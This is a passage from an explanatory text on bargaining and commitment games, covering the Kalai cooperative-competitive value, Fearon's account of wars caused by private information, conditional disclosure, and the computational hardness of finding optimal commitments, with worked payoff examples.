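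| | Second vendor at airport | Second vendor at beach |
|---|---|---|
| **First vendor at airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **First vendor at beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach wherever the other goes, so both go there and make $400 together. They could make $680 if the second vendor went to the airport. The calculation splits the game into a competitive part and a cooperative part.

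1. In each cell, take half the difference between the vendors' payoffs. Treat this as a contest in which the first vendor tries to make the number as large as possible and the second tries to make it as small as possible. Both go to the beach, and the result is 100.
2. In each cell, take half the sum of the payoffs. The highest figure is 340, with the first vendor at the beach and the second at the airport.
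3. The first vendor gets 340 + 100 = 440, and the second gets 340 − 100 = 240.

The second vendor therefore goes to the airport, and the first pays him $160 of the $600 he makes at the beach. Each ends up $140 better off than when both went to the beach. If they couldn't pay each other, the Nash bargaining solution would be to toss a coin for the beach, which would earn them $420 and $140 on average.

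Payments can also settle disputes about which standard of fairness to use. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that the major bargaining and arbitration methods that account for threats agree when two players know each other's payoffs and can pay each other. Once the players have fixed what happens without a deal, they can transfer the gain between them dollar for dollar, and the methods all divide it equally. The two AGIs that went to war disagreed because Row could use all 100 units and Column only 50. If Row could take everything and pay Column in money that both valued equally, each could get as much as 100, and both standards would give them 50 each.

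Kalai and Kalai derive their value from five axioms. The players' total must be as large as possible. A player who does better than the other in every cell must get the larger value. Adding a fixed sum to a player's payoff in every cell adds the same sum to that player's value. Adding a strategy that only mixes two existing ones changes neither player's value. Giving a player another strategy never lowers that player's value. Kalai and Kalai defend this last axiom by arguing that an arbiter should reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them.

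That axiom makes disarmament unattractive, because a player can never raise its own value by giving up an option but may raise it by acquiring a weapon. Column's button, which reduced only Row's payoff, by 10, moved 5 from Row to Column. But a bomb that hurts both equally has no effect on the division in the destruction game, because the contest depends on the difference between payoffs, which is zero whether both defect or somebody destroys. The cooperative-competitive value is still 3 each even if Column moves first and Row can use its threat. The ROSE value resists the button but not this threat, which gave Row 3.5.

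A computer can find the cooperative-competitive value quickly from a table of payoffs. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a simple formula for a value that works with any number of players and equals the cooperative-competitive value when there are two. Kalai and Kalai say their method requires players who can make binding agreements with payments and who care only about average amounts of money, so that a certain $50 is worth the same to them as a 50% chance of $100. The method therefore doesn't suit a vendor who would go bankrupt without today's takings.

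The vendors must also know each other's profits. If only the second vendor knows how much he would lose at the airport, he has a reason to exaggerate the loss. Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Cooperation and Competition in Strategic Games with Private Information*, extend the value to such cases and describe mechanisms in which players have no incentive to lie. According to their later paper, these mechanisms reach the most efficient outcome only in restricted classes of games.

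### How private information causes wars

Fearon illustrates why war is puzzling with two states that have $100 to divide. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. Because of those costs, war is worth only $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The room for a deal can disappear if the states disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each values war at $80, so satisfying both would take $160. In this example, no deal is possible once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 per cent.

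Two fully rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon concludes that they can disagree only if at least one knows something the other doesn't. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know, but each has reasons not to. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it because an enemy who learns its plans can prepare for them.

Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Announcing this would not have helped, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

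A similar dispute with invented figures shows how a state can rationally risk war. Row and Column have 100 to divide, and war costs each of them 20. Column has an 80 per cent chance of winning if it is strong and 30 per cent if it is weak, and only Column knows which it is. War is therefore worth 60 to a strong Column and 10 to a weak one. Row makes a single offer, which Column accepts if it is at least as good as war.

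If Row offers 60, there is never a war and Row keeps 40. If Row offers 10, a weak Column accepts and Row keeps 90, but a strong Column fights. Row then wins one time in five and loses 20 by fighting, so its average payoff from war is zero. Suppose Row thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Column is strong. Offering 10 earns Row 72 on average rather than 40, so Row takes the risk, and war breaks out one time in five.

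A strong Column would like to tell Row that it is strong, but a weak Column would make the same claim to get 60 instead of 10, so Row learns nothing from it. Column could make its claim more believable by doing something a weak state would lose too much by doing. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops and signing alliances. But some of the most convincing signals work because they risk starting a war, so they don't reliably prevent one.

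### Conditional disclosure

Suppose Column could invite inspectors who would report its strength accurately. In many settings, this alone solves the problem. Strong states let the inspectors in, so everybody takes a refusal as a sign of weakness, which makes it hard for weak states to hide their weakness. Economists call this process unravelling.

DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, show how disclosure can fail. In their example, adapted from earlier work on war, a country has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who measure the country's strength will also find the weak point, which lets the other country launch a sneak attack. Without the inspection, the other country would have to guess between the two places, and a wrong guess would do it too much harm to justify the risk.

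In the example with Row and Column, suppose a sneak attack would reduce Column's payoff by 30. If a strong Column lets the inspectors in, Row offers it 60 and then attacks the weak point, which leaves Column with 30. Column does better by refusing the inspection and fighting a war, which gives it 60. Row can't tell from the refusal that Column is strong, because a weak Column might refuse too.

Conditional disclosure removes this obstacle. Column commits to admitting the inspectors only if Row has committed to leaving the weak point alone and to offering, say, 70 if Column proves to be strong. A strong Column then gets 70 instead of 60, and Row keeps 30 instead of the 0 it expects from war. If Row keeps offering 10 to a Column that doesn't prove its strength, Row's average payoff rises from 72 to 78, and there are no wars. Row has to commit before the inspection, because afterwards it would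 prefer to attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for commitments of this kind. The players can support any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it to, given what it privately knows. If one player submits a different device, the others share their private information with each other but not with the deviator, and then punish it. They have to withhold the information because the deviator might use it to escape the punishment.

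Verified disclosure makes more outcomes achievable, because players can refuse to cooperate until the others have proved their private facts. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges allowed conditional commitments but not such proof, so it covered only outcomes in which no player could gain by lying.

In the version that uses simulation, each program runs the others and reveals its information if they reveal theirs and cooperate. The programs use shared random numbers to decide when to stop simulating, so they all stop together. Since each program sometimes discloses and cooperates without checking, a program that cheats can gain a little. If the chance of this is 1 per cent at each level of simulation, the cheating program can gain on average at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

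A program that others can read may give away the secret it is meant to protect. To prevent this, an agent can keep its private information separate from its decision-making code and show only the code. Alternatively, each agent can put a copy of itself in a sealed box, where the copies read each other in full but report only what each program would do and any facts it has agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send anything else, the box deletes its contents. Both methods depend on hardware or software that all sides trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency their framework requires at the time they wrote.

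Conditional disclosure also has to come at the right point in a staged agreement. The states should ban sneak attacks before they reveal their weak points, and reveal their strength before they divide the territory, because the division depends on how strong each state is.

### The size of the search

Even players with no secrets may be unable to find a good agreement, because there can be too many joint policies to search. Suppose two agents can each make 10 different observations and choose among 4 actions after each. A policy names an action for every observation, so each agent has 4¹⁰ policies, or just over a million. That makes 4²⁰ joint policies, about 1.1 trillion. A computer checking a million per second would need almost 13 days to check them all.

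If both agents ban one action throughout, 3²⁰ joint policies remain, which is about 3.5 billion, or 0.3 per cent of the original number. The same computer could check them in under an hour.

With 20 observations each, the ban removes an even larger proportion of joint policies but helps much less. It leaves one in 100,000, which is still about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, and checking them would take nearly 400,000 years. The agents would have far fewer to check if they committed to treating similar observations alike. If each agent sorts its 20 observations into five groups and chooses one action for each group, about a million joint policies remain, even with all four actions available. However, the agents can then no longer respond to differences within a group, some of which may matter.

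### How hard it is to find the best commitment

There are often faster methods than checking every possibility. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm studied games in which a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a random one, before a follower chooses. In a two-player game, the leader can find, for each of the follower's actions, the best commitment that would make the follower choose it, and then pick the best of these commitments. Finding each commitment is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. But with three players, or when the follower has private information, finding the best commitment is NP-hard.

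In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) let the leader promise payments as well as commit to a strategy. In one of their examples, the leader needs both.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Middle | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Top** | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |
| **Leader plays Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

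The leader does better with Bottom whatever the follower does. The follower therefore chooses Middle, which gives the leader 0 and the follower 2. The leader would prefer Left, but to get it with payments alone, it would have to pay 2, which is all it stands to gain. It can instead commit to playing Top a third of the time and promise to pay 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. All three actions are then worth two thirds to the follower, so a slightly larger promise makes Left the best, and the leader gets about one third on average. Playing Top some of the time makes Middle less attractive, and the payment offsets Right's advantage over Left.

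This commitment is optimal only for the leader. The follower's payoff falls from 2 to 2/3, and the players' combined payoff falls from 2 to 1. A fast method for finding optimal commitments can therefore also find effective ways to exploit the other player.

Promised payments don't make the problem hard when there are two players and no private information. With more than two players, the problem becomes NP-hard if only the leader can commit, even when the leader has a single action and can choose only what to pay. The followers then play a game among themselves, and the leader has to find payments that lead to a good equilibrium of that game.

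Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if the leader can send the followers signals that depend on its own action, a computer can quickly find the best commitment for any number of players, provided none has private information. The followers then have to reach a correlated equilibrium, whose conditions can be written as linear constraints and handled by linear programming. In Chicken, for example, the condition for obeying an instruction to swerve was only that one probability be no larger than another. If a follower has private information, finding the best commitment is NP-hard with or without signals.

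These results measure speed relative to the size of the payoff table, which can be misleading. In the example with 10 observations, the table has 1.1 trillion entries, one for every joint policy. A method that is fast relative to the table's size may still be far too slow, unless the game has structure that allows a shorter description.

Checking someone else's proposed agreement can be hard too. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that testing whether a given disarmament is a safe Pareto improvement is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. Computer scientists believe this problem is easier than the NP-complete ones, but they know of no method that is fast in every case. The difficulty is in matching the outcomes before and after disarmament. Comparing each player's security level after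 a ban with its baseline is easier. In a two-player game, linear programming does this quickly, but the test rejects some bans that would help both sides.
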